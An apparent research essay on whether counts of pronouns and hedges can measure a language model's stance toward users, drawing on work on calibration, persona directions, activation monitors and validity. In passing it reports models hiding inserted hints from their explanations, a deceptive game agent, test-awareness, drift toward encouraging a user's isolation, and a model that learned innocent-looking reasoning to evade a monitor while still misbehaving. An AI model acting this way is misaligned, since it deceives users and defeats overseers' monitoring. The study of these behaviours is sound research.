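The bigger problem is that average confidence hardly differed from one hedge to another. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidences divided by their mean. If the mean were 0.8, Qwen3-32B's spread of 0.17 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.14 across "perhaps", "I think" and all the other hedges. This probably also explains some of the small errors, because a single number can predict the confidence for every hedge when the values are nearly the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error on the same task (0.08) and one of the smallest spreads (also 0.08).

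Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked the hedges across tasks came from including sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, agreement between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B, where 1 would mean the same order in every task and 0 no relationship. Readers can therefore learn something about the model's confidence from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but usually not from which hedge it is. This suits a simple count, which treats all hedges alike.

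For several models, the same hedge also went with higher confidence on tasks where the model was more accurate (correlations above 0.6). "I think" in an answer about a famous novel may therefore go with more confidence than "I think" in an answer about an obscure film, so comparing hedges across topics will partly measure how hard the topics are.

Liu and Cohan also suggest that models use some hedges automatically. Hedges used when the model's confidence was high showed the largest gap between that confidence and how sure a human reader would think the model was. Hedges used when confidence was low looked more like real expressions of doubt. A researcher who counted both kinds together would be mixing habits of style with signs of uncertainty.

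These results may overstate how well hedges reflect a model's uncertainty, because the system prompt told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. In ordinary conversation, a model has no such instruction and may hedge because its training rewarded politeness or caution.

### Does training improve the match?

Eikema and colleagues tried to train models to hedge in line with their confidence. They had three small open models answer 5,654 factual questions ten times each, and used repeated sampling to estimate each model's confidence in each answer. They then added the matching phrase, from "it is impossible" to "it is certain", and trained the model on the results. They didn't need humans to supply correct answers, because the aim was to match the model's own confidence.

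To evaluate the models, the researchers compared confidence with decisiveness, meaning how certain an answer sounds to a reader:

Score for one claim = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

They averaged the scores within ten bands of confidence, then across the bands, so that the many confident answers wouldn't dominate.

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
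| Before training, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| After training, hedge worked into the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| After training, hedge added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The gains carried over to two other collections of questions, and OLMo 2 13B's accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points. But a model can score well even when its hedges are unrelated to its confidence. If it answered every question with "it's possible", at a decisiveness of 0.5, its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average, and it would score 0.75, about as well as the trained models. Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for hedges unrelated to confidence, which is true of a model that always sounds certain. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its score in each band equals its confidence there, which averages about 0.5.

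The sample answers suggest that training taught the models to vary their hedges instead of writing "possible" every time. Before training, OLMo 2 13B answered without hedging that Bruce Beresford directed *Two of Us*. When asked to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson instead, cited IMDb and added that it couldn't be certain. After training, it wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The wording is odd for an answer, but the doubt is warranted because the model had given three different names. It wrote "very likely" for Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else*. A correlation between hedges and confidence across all the answers would show how general this pattern is.

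*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also reports that, on one set of factual questions, a fine-tuned model's hedges gave better estimates of confidence than stated percentages or a method based on sampling. But people interpret the same hedge quite differently, so even a well-trained model can't choose a phrase that sounds equally sure to everyone.

Another approach edits the model's replies without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the hedges in a finished answer to match an estimate of the model's confidence. It did better than prompting the model to hedge properly. In a product using such a system, a count of hedges would depend on how the editing works and could be very weak evidence of the model's manner toward the user.

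### Uncertainty or distance?

Measuring a model's confidence can show that a hedge doesn't reflect low confidence. For example, a model might give the friendly reply, "I think you could restart it, and we can read the log together." If ten more replies sampled from the same prompt all recommend a restart, its confidence in that advice is fairly high. "I think" may then be politeness, a habit from training or a way of keeping some distance from the user, and sampling doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If half the replies recommend something else, the hedge may be accurate.

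A researcher interested in distance would therefore subtract the hedging that uncertainty explains:

Extra hedging = observed hedging − hedging expected at that level of confidence

The expected amount of hedging has to come from the same model on the same kind of task, because Liu and Cohan found that the meaning of hedges changes between tasks. The researcher can then change only what the model is told about the user. In the study by Li, Menon and colleagues, models tended to hedge more when told that the user was lonely or angry. If repeated sampling showed that a model was equally confident with and without that information, the added hedges would have to come from something other than doubt about the answer. The same comparison could show whether the deceptive agent in the detective game hedged because it was less sure of its story.

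Extra hedging would be a much better starting point than the raw count of hedges, which goes up whenever a user asks something difficult. It still wouldn't prove that the model was distancing itself, since people also hedge to be gentle with someone who is upset.

### A direction for the default character

Persona is harder to measure than confidence because there is no obvious number for it. One candidate comes from the network's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a token. A direction is another list of the same length, and a projection measures how far the activations point along it:

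Projection = activations · direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The direction is scaled to length 1. In a toy network with two numbers, activations of (3, 4) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates a model's default character from the other characters it can play. They used three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

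1. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each role.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which produced 1,200 replies per role. It also gave 1,200 replies as itself.
3. An LLM judge identified the replies that failed to play the role, and the researchers removed them.
4. They averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining replies, which gave one list of numbers per role.
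5. They subtracted the average of the lists for fully played roles from the average for the default replies.

The result is the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto it means that the model's activity resembles its activity as the default assistant, and a low one means that it resembles the average of the other characters. When the researchers looked for the main direction in which the roles differed, without forcing them into this order, they found consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, with the default assistant close to one extreme.

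The researchers also changed the activations directly, which is better evidence that the axis matters. When they pushed Qwen3-32B away from the assistant end, it adopted roles more completely. Told to be an economist and asked where it came from, the unaltered model began, "I was developed in China by the Tongyi Lab", while the altered one began, "I was born in the vibrant city of São Paulo". Counting pronouns and tenses would not reveal that the model had switched from speaking as a program to speaking as a person born in Brazil, because both openings have one "I" and the same past-tense verb.

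### Which messages move a model

Lu and colleagues then tracked the projection through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed near their default character during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when the user worked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed whether AI systems are self-aware.

Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away from it. In one such demand, the user accused the model of "still hedging". The content of the latest message alone predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the model's previous reply. The models'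 position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said.

A model can drift far from its default character while its wording remains close to the user. In one conversation, a simulated user was cutting off contact with other people, and Qwen drifted far from the assistant end and promised, "I will be with you forever." That sentence has an "I", a "you" and no hedges, so it is very close by the markers of addressee distance, but the model was encouraging the user's isolation. When the researchers prevented this drift by keeping the projection above a minimum, Qwen still offered emotional support but nudged the user toward other people.

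In that case, at least, the model used closer wording when it left its default character and treated the user worse. The researchers picked the example to illustrate a danger, so it can't show how often this happens. The axis also doesn't measure good conduct. Models at the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel.

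### What roles have in common

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) analysed the activations in more detail using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a small number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or behaviour. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, replied to emotional messages either as itself or in the role of a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories about other characters. The researchers measured the features at "you" in the user's message, at "I" in the reply, and at the markers between the message and the reply.

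The model kept much of the default assistant when it played the roles. A feature that, when amplified, makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each of the four roles. But features for the assistant's typical traits were active in at most 2.2% of the story samples. So playing a dog seems to add something to the assistant, while a story character is closer to a separate speaker.

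All of these speakers can say "I", and a word count can't distinguish the assistant's "I" from one in a story, although the features behind them are very different. The result is also relevant to the study of caregivers, in which instructions to act as a peer changed three models' pronouns. A model might say "I" more often in such a role while much of the activity associated with the assistant stays the same. Gemma's four roles were simple and its replies were only 50 tokens long, so this is only a possibility for longer conversations with a subtler persona.

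Danilov and colleagues also found features that were active when the model spoke from inside a role or story, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. The feature they studied most closely was active in 4.3% of the ordinary assistant samples and 23% for one group of messages from stressed users. Some of the replies were theatrical, with stage directions. When they checked Llama 3.1 8B, it drifted into this state over several turns, whereas Gemma entered it at once. Strong emotion therefore seems to move models away from their ordinary manner by both measures, although Danilov and colleagues present the link to the Assistant Axis as a hypothesis.

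### The missing regression

Neither study relates its measure to counts of pronouns or hedges. Danilov and colleagues use pronouns only as places to read the features, and Lu and colleagues mention hedging only in examples. The obvious next step is a regression, which estimates how well several measurements together predict another:

Projection = a + b₁(I) + b₂(you) + b₃(inclusive we) + b₄(hedges) + b₅(passives) + user's message + error

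Each marker would be a rate per 100 words in one reply, and its b would be the change in the projection when that marker rises by one and everything else stays the same. The formula has to include the user's message, as in the exit experiment, because a user's distress moves the model along the axis and may also make it write "you" more often. The markers have to improve the prediction for conversations the researcher didn't use to fit the formula.

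Lu and colleagues averaged the projection over the words of the reply. The activations at a word partly encode that word, so a reply that uses "you" often could have an unusual projection just because of the activations at "you". Measuring the projection at the last token before the reply begins would avoid this problem, and Danilov and colleagues' results suggest that the activations there already contain plenty of information about the speaker.

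An experiment would be even more convincing. A researcher could push the model along the axis while keeping the user's message the same, then count the markers in the replies. If "you" and hedges didn't change, they would be poor markers of this kind of persona, however well they correlated with it in ordinary conversations. If they changed in the same way in several models, a count could serve as a rough warning that a model had left its default character. The researcher would still have to look at the model's conduct to find out whether the user was better or worse off.

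### Pronouns in the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, and researchers shouldn't pool the reasoning with the reply. In an example from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning begins, "Okay, the user wants to list the five greatest scientists". The model isn't addressing the user at that point, so "the user" isn't cold in the way it would be if a person said it to your face.

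Suppose a 50-word reply contains "you" four times, or 8 times per 100 words, and follows 200 words of reasoning that never use "you". Counting the reasoning and the reply together gives a rate of 1.6 per 100 words. If the model reasoned for longer before giving the same reply, the rate would fall further and the model would seem more distant, though it may have been taking more care over the user's problem.

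Even within a model's reasoning, pronouns depend on where information comes from. Hao and colleagues gave models the same hint, to leave an item out of a list, in one of three places. When the hint was in the user's message, the model wrote that "the user" wanted the item left out. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to "the assistant's" thinking. The model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" only when the researchers inserted the hint into the reasoning itself. The "I" showed that the model treated the researchers' words as its own.

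A researcher can't settle the matter by asking the model, either. The inserted hints changed the models' answers in most cases. But when Hao and colleagues asked why an item was missing, the models did not mention the more extreme hints more than 90% of the time, and usually gave a respectable reason instead. A model's explanation of why it hedged or stopped saying "we" might be no more reliable.

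### Cost and access

The main attraction of word counts is that almost anyone can use them.

| Method | What it requires | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | The text of the replies | Wording |
| Repeated sampling | Many replies to the same question and a way to detect contradictions | Consistency of the answer |
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities, which a chat app doesn't show | Probability of a particular wording |
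| Assistant Axis or sparse autoencoder | The model's weights | Internal activity |

Generating ten extra samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as the reply itself, and comparing them takes more. Reading activations takes little computation once the model is running, but outsiders can do it only in models whose weights are public, so Lu and colleagues couldn't test the leading commercial models. None of the three models they did test used step-by-step reasoning. Someone who suspects that a commercial chatbot has become distant has little to go on besides its words.

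AI companies have access to both a model's words and its weights, and they increasingly want to study what happens inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If written reasoning becomes less informative, there is little reason to expect the pronouns in the final reply to supply the missing information.

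A newer tool translates activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt version is to the original, the more information the description must have contained. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. It can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as their occupation. That makes it a promising way to study stance, although training rewarded the descriptions only for allowing the activation to be rebuilt, not for being accurate in any other way.

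Lindsey argues that less informative outputs and reasoning make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. So if a word count and an internal monitor gave conflicting results about a model's manner toward a user, a researcher would have to check both against what the model did rather than assume the monitor was right.

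## Rival explanations and what a valid probe would require

Suppose a chat model's replies contain half as many uses of "we" this month as last month, and the drop is too large to be chance. To conclude that the model has become colder towards its users, a researcher needs evidence that a lower count indicates coldness, and has to rule out other reasons for the drop, such as a new system prompt or a month of shorter questions.

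### A regularity is not yet a trait

Lin (2027) argues in a review, *From Prompts to Constructs*, that many psychological studies of language models lack this evidence. Lin calls the result a "measurement phantom", a statistical regularity in a model's output that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon. In one example, models seemed to have human-like moral preferences until other researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which reversed many of the preferences. In another, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

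Lin draws on a strict condition from measurement theory, under which a score measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. By this standard, the rate of "we" measures warmth only if the model has something that can properly be called warmth, and "we" becomes rarer because that warmth has declined. The causal requirement resembles Šekrst's condition for trusting what a model says about itself. Psychologists studying people can usually take the existence requirement for granted, since people clearly can be warm or cold.

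Consistent scores are not enough to make a probe valid. Lin gives the example of a fever thermometer, which shows its highest reading every time it is put in boiling water and reveals very little about how hot the water is. A model's rate of "we" could be equally uninformative about its stance toward the user if the rate is the same in every conversation.

A good reply to this objection is that a probe can be useful without measuring an inner state. If a low rate of "we" predicts that a model will overlook its users' mistakes, a company can use that rate to choose which conversations to check without claiming that the model is cold. Lin's framework leaves some room for this. Researchers who use a language model only to classify text may need to show only that its classifications are accurate and reliable. They face heavier requirements when they describe the model itself in psychological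 terms.

Lin also reports that, although questionnaires often fail to predict how a model will write, an indirect test based on the model's associations with 5,000 neutral words predicted the sentiment of its texts, with correlations above 0.85. This is encouraging, but the test used one aspect of a model's language to predict another. A probe of stance has to predict conduct from language, which is a larger inference.

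The reply therefore works only for a modest claim. Without a theory of why the marker predicts the conduct, nobody can say in advance when it will stop doing so, as "sorry" stopped predicting refusals in OpenAI's models within about two years. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) warns against validating a model as a tool and then drawing conclusions about its psychology. A count that predicts overlooked mistakes should therefore be called a predictor of overlooked mistakes, because people will read much more into a "warmth score".

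### Other reasons for a count to change

Even a modest predictor fails if something other than stance changes the count, and the most obvious candidate is the topic, along with the kind of text it calls for. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared what 348 organisations and individuals wrote to the European Commission about its planned AI law with their answers to a questionnaire in the same consultation. Relative to the other respondents, business associations expressed much more concern about AI in their public texts than in the questionnaire, while public authorities expressed less. The same respondent can thus sound more or less worried depending on the form and the audience. A model that writes a condolence letter after a bug report will change its pronouns for similar reasons.

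The usual control is to ask every model the same questions, but a small change to a question can lead a model to infer other changes. Lin describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model apparently inferred that competitors' prices had changed too, and its simulated customers at first bought more as the price rose. Similarly, a model that is told its user is angry may infer that its earlier advice failed, and hedge its next advice for that reason. Researchers can state that the earlier advice worked, but drawing attention to it may have its own effect.

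Length is easier to measure but just as misleading. If each word has a 1% chance of starting a hedge, a 14-word text has a 13% chance of containing at least one, and a 70-word text has a 51% chance. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports about these average lengths for people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, respectively, when they tried to talk quiz-takers into an answer. Counting the chats that contained a hedge could easily have made Claude look more hesitant than the people, although it hedged less for its length. Length can't explain the result in the detective game RogueAI, where the deceptive agent hedged in more of its answers even though they were shorter.

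Rates per 100 words remove the simplest form of this problem. A form that is harder to remove appears in research on mirroring, or reusing the other speaker's language. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, studied English dialogues in which 16 Llama and Gemma models replaced one speaker. All 16 reused more grammatical patterns from the human turn they were answering than from a random turn in another conversation. Their vocabulary was also closer to that turn than the original human reply's was.

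Post-trained models seemed to mirror more than base models, with 56% higher odds of reusing a given pattern. But their replies also contained more grammatical structure, so there were more chances for a match. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same amount of structure, the post-trained models' odds were about 40% lower than the base models'. This adjustment may explain why an earlier study of other stylistic features found less mirroring after post-training.

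A user who writes "Can we fix this?" invites a "we" in return. Researchers can control for this mirroring by sending the same request with and without "we", and with and without hedges. Eberstadt's random turn is also a useful baseline because it shows how much overlap arises when there is nothing to mirror. But it doesn't separate mirroring from staying on topic, since a reply to a question about servers will resemble the question anyway.

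An operator's instructions can remove nearly all the markers at once. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a system prompt with seven rules that banned, among other things, first-person pronouns, hedges, apologies and pleasantries. The model worked through 30 programming tasks, 13 times each, with and without the rules.

| Matches in 390 conversations | No system prompt | Seven rules |
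|---|---|---|
| All markers | 1,233 | 33 |
| First-person pronouns | 735 | 1 |
| Hedges | 116 | 23 |
| Average words per conversation | 528 | 267 |

The number of hedges fell by 80%, but the replies were also about half as long, so hedges per word fell by about 61%. Miller didn't check whether the advice got better or worse. Researchers using a model's API can rule out changes to the system prompt as an explanation by setting the prompt themselves and keeping it fixed.

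Researchers can't always keep the model fixed, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. It helps to record the date and version of every reply, and to run the old and new versions side by side while both are available.

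A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice in which some answers were subtly harmful, then checked whether the model turned down resources and powers that its task didn't require. With three-quarters of the answers harmful, a copy that reasoned before answering behaved almost exactly like a copy trained only on good advice. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same copy gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the good-advice copy did. Pronoun counts could also depend on this setting. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so researchers should count pronouns with reasoning both on and off.

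Models may also write differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. The exam-like wording made its reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, with little gain in accuracy. That wording usually also asked the model to show its steps, which accounts for some of the extra length. In another comparison, 13–17% of answers were hedged when the prompt praised caution and 4% when it praised competence. With 24 answers per condition, that is three or four hedged answers against one, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result is still a reason to keep words like "careful" out of a prompt meant to measure hedging.

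Researchers can look for signs that a model suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an LLM judge that rates replies and reasoning from 0 (no sign of suspicion) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being evaluated). These rates are lower bounds, because a model can suspect a test without revealing it in the text. Kaplan instead had two judges rate how much each question looked like a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less change than the others, which is reassuring, but suspicion could still have affected the answers to all of them.

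The markers also differ between languages. Italian usually drops subject pronouns, so "you can restart it" becomes *puoi riavviarlo*, with no word for "you", and *credo* ("I believe") counts as a hedge but not as an "I". A simple pronoun count would therefore make an Italian model look more reserved than an English one, even if both treated their users identically.

French and German pronouns can express distance that the English "you" can't. When a French model moves from *tu* to *vous*, or a German one from *du* to *Sie*, it has switched to the formal word for "you", but a program that counts all second-person pronouns together will show no change. The share of second-person pronouns that are formal would be a better marker than the total count, though it may mainly reflect the user's own choice of pronoun or the company's house style.

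Comparisons across languages also tend to change several things at once. Ahmed and colleagues compared formal Urdu headings with casual English ones, so any difference in the replies could come from the language or the formality. In a similar case, Lin recommends crossing the two factors, which here would mean adding formal English and casual Urdu headings. For most purposes, it is simpler to compare a model only with itself in the same language.

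### Why most flagged replies would be truthful

A marker can survive all these controls and still be useless for judging a single reply, because the conduct it is supposed to detect may be rare. Candussio and colleagues found at least one hedge in 29.8% of the deceptive agent's answers and in 16.6% of the truthful agent's. Suppose that these rates hold for an ordinary chatbot and that 5% of its replies are deceptive. Then 10,000 replies divide up like this:

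| | Deceptive | Truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 149 | 1,577 | 1,726 |
| Without a hedge | 351 | 7,923 | 8,274 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A program that flags every reply with a hedge is right in 149 of 1,726 cases:

Share of flagged replies that are deceptive = (0.05 × 0.298) / (0.05 × 0.298 + 0.95 × 0.166) ≈ 8.6%

More than 90% of the flagged replies are truthful, and the program misses 351 of the 500 deceptive replies. For half of the flags to be right, only 1.6% of truthful replies could contain a hedge, which is about a tenth of the rate in the game and less often than an honest assistant should hedge when it answers hard questions.

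Using all the word counts together doesn't help much. RogueAI's program would judge about 69% of single agents correctly. If it is equally accurate on deceptive and non-deceptive agents, and 5% of agents are deceptive, about 10% of the agents it flags will actually be deceptive.

Choosing between two agents is much easier, mainly because the player knows that exactly one of them is deceptive. That raises the starting probability from 5% to 50%, so the same hedge in a single reply would mean a 64% chance of deception instead of 8.6%. If both agents answer the same question and only one hedges, the chance that the hedger is the deceptive one rises slightly further, to 68%, assuming the two answers are independent. Most of the difference between 8.6% and 68% therefore comes from what the player knew beforehand, since the hedge provides about the same evidence in each case.

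Several replies from one model are more informative than a single reply. A hedge multiplies the odds of deception by 29.8/16.6, or about 1.8, so five hedged replies would raise the probability of deception from 5% to about 50% if each were independent evidence. They usually aren't independent. For example, five replies about the same obscure software bug will all contain hedges for the same innocent reason.

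The marker could still help a reviewer decide what to read first. A reviewer with time for 1,726 replies would find about 86 deceptive ones by reading at random and 149 by reading the hedged ones. The marker is useful for this as long as nobody assumes that a flagged reply is deceptive.

### Word counts or LLM judges

Counting words takes little compute and gives the same result every time, whereas an LLM judge has to run a large model on every reply, which soon becomes expensive for monitoring a busy product.

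However, a judge can use context, which a word search ignores. In Miller's data, after the seven rules had removed most of the hedges, many of the remaining matches were phrases such as "could be shorter" about a piece of code, which express no doubt by the model. Miller also had to leave "hello" off the list of pleasantries because 92% of its 148 occurrences in the ordinary replies were inside program code, where printing "hello" is a traditional exercise.

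A judge may also detect patterns that no word list covers. Liu and colleagues tested whether models repeated themselves more than people did. The share of words that a persuader had already used was nearly the same for people (43.4%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (44.5%). But when a newer Claude model counted repeated rhetorical and grammatical features, it found 3.1 per conversation for people and 5.3 for 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this gap may be due to length, since 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five times as much. A judge's counts need the same correction for length as a word search's.

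Judges are now also very consistent. When Kaplan had a judge label 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina had a large Qwen model score the consultation texts five times for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainable AI. Agreement between the runs was above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the scores correlated only weakly with the same respondents' questionnaire answers (0.03 to 0.18).

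Part of the explanation is that the judge assessed whether the text discussed safety risks, while the questionnaire measured how concerned the respondent was. Nearly everyone who wrote about safety expressed some concern, so the judge could hardly tell mild concern from severe. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't claim that the questionnaire is the truth, and they tested only one model. But their result is a warning that a judge can consistently measure something slightly different from what matters. For example, a judge could rate the warmth of replies consistently without its ratings indicating whether the model would point out a user's mistake.

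Kaplan argues that a judge's biases matter less when it compares a model before and after a change, because a constant bias cancels out. That is convincing for most purposes, but not for stance. Suppose a judge rates replies as more helpful when they sound friendly. If a company retrains its model to sound friendlier by saying "we" more often, the judge's helpfulness scores will rise even if the advice stays the same, because the bias acts on what changed. To avoid this, the researcher can have another model rewrite every reply in the same neutral style, check that the content is unchanged, and show the judge only the rewritten versions.

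The two methods work well together, since a word search can find every "we" and the judge then has to sort only the sentences that contain it.

### A validation procedure

Suppose a company wants to know whether a low rate of "you" and inclusive "we" is a sign that its model has stopped pointing out mistakes that users have missed. It should first measure whether the model points out such mistakes, and look at the wording afterward. The researchers write, say, 30 situations that each contain a mistake, such as a user who wants to restart a server although the log shows that its disk is full. They define in advance what counts as pointing out each mistake, then score the neutral rewrites of the model's replies by that standard.

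The prompts must differ only in what the researchers mean to vary. Kaplan wrote each question in six paraphrases, a sensible protection against quirks of phrasing. In a probe of stance, the paraphrases should also balance the user's own "we" and hedges across conditions, so that mirroring affects each condition equally. The system prompt, language and reasoning setting should stay the same. Kaplan treats the question as the unit when calculating uncertainty, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

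Next, the researchers need to know how much the count varies when nothing has changed. Kaplan had every version of a model answer all the questions twice and compared the two sets, whose true difference is zero. In a typical case, the share of acceptable answers still differed by about 3 percentage points. This variation sets the smallest change that the test can reliably detect:

Smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

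If the standard error for "you" and "we" is 0.5 per 100 words, the test will detect a real change of 1.4 per 100 words 80% of the time. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. Noise also limits how well the marker can predict other measures. Lin points out that a score with a reliability of 0.4 can't be expected to correlate with anything at more than √0.4, or about 0.63, however close the underlying relationship is.

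A probe should compare each model's language with that model's own baseline. Llama and GPT-4o-mini used "I" at such different rates with the same caregivers that a threshold suited to one would be far off for the other.

The strongest test deliberately changes the model's conduct. The researchers could follow Kaplan's design and train several copies of the model on sets of example replies in which 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% overlook the user's mistake, keeping the rate of "you" and "we" the same in every set. The copy trained on the 0% set is a better baseline than the original model, because any training can shift a model's behaviour. If the rate of "we" in the copies' own replies falls as the share of bad examples rises, the marker follows the conduct. The researchers should also run the test in reverse, by changing the wording with a system prompt like Miller's and checking whether the model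 still points out mistakes. If it does, the marker can't be used to judge conduct wherever the operator sets the tone.

After that, the marker has to predict the model's conduct in conversations that weren't used to choose the marker. These should cover new topics, because new replies to the old questions would be too easy a test. The prediction also has to be more accurate than one based only on topic and reply length.

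A claim about persona needs many models as well as many replies. Lin warns that a thousand replies from one model are not like answers from a thousand people. If the company wants to show that models which use "we" less also point out fewer mistakes, its sample size is the number of models. With 16 models, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and models from the same developer provide less evidence than independent ones.

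The whole test has to be repeated for each new version of the model, including updates released under an old name. This is tedious, but most of it can be automated once the situations and the scoring exist. A company that skips it may be relying on a marker that no longer works.

A marker that passes can still lose its value if the company trains on it. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model monitored a model's reasoning, and training penalised the first model whenever the monitor caught it misbehaving. The first model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on misbehaving. Learning to say "we" would be even easier, since a model can add the word to any reply without changing anything else. The marker can also lose its value, more slowly, if a company uses it only to choose which trained model to release, because the company will tend to pick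 models that say "we" for reasons other than the stance it is meant to indicate. To keep the marker as a warning sign, a company has to leave it out of both the reward and the choice of model.
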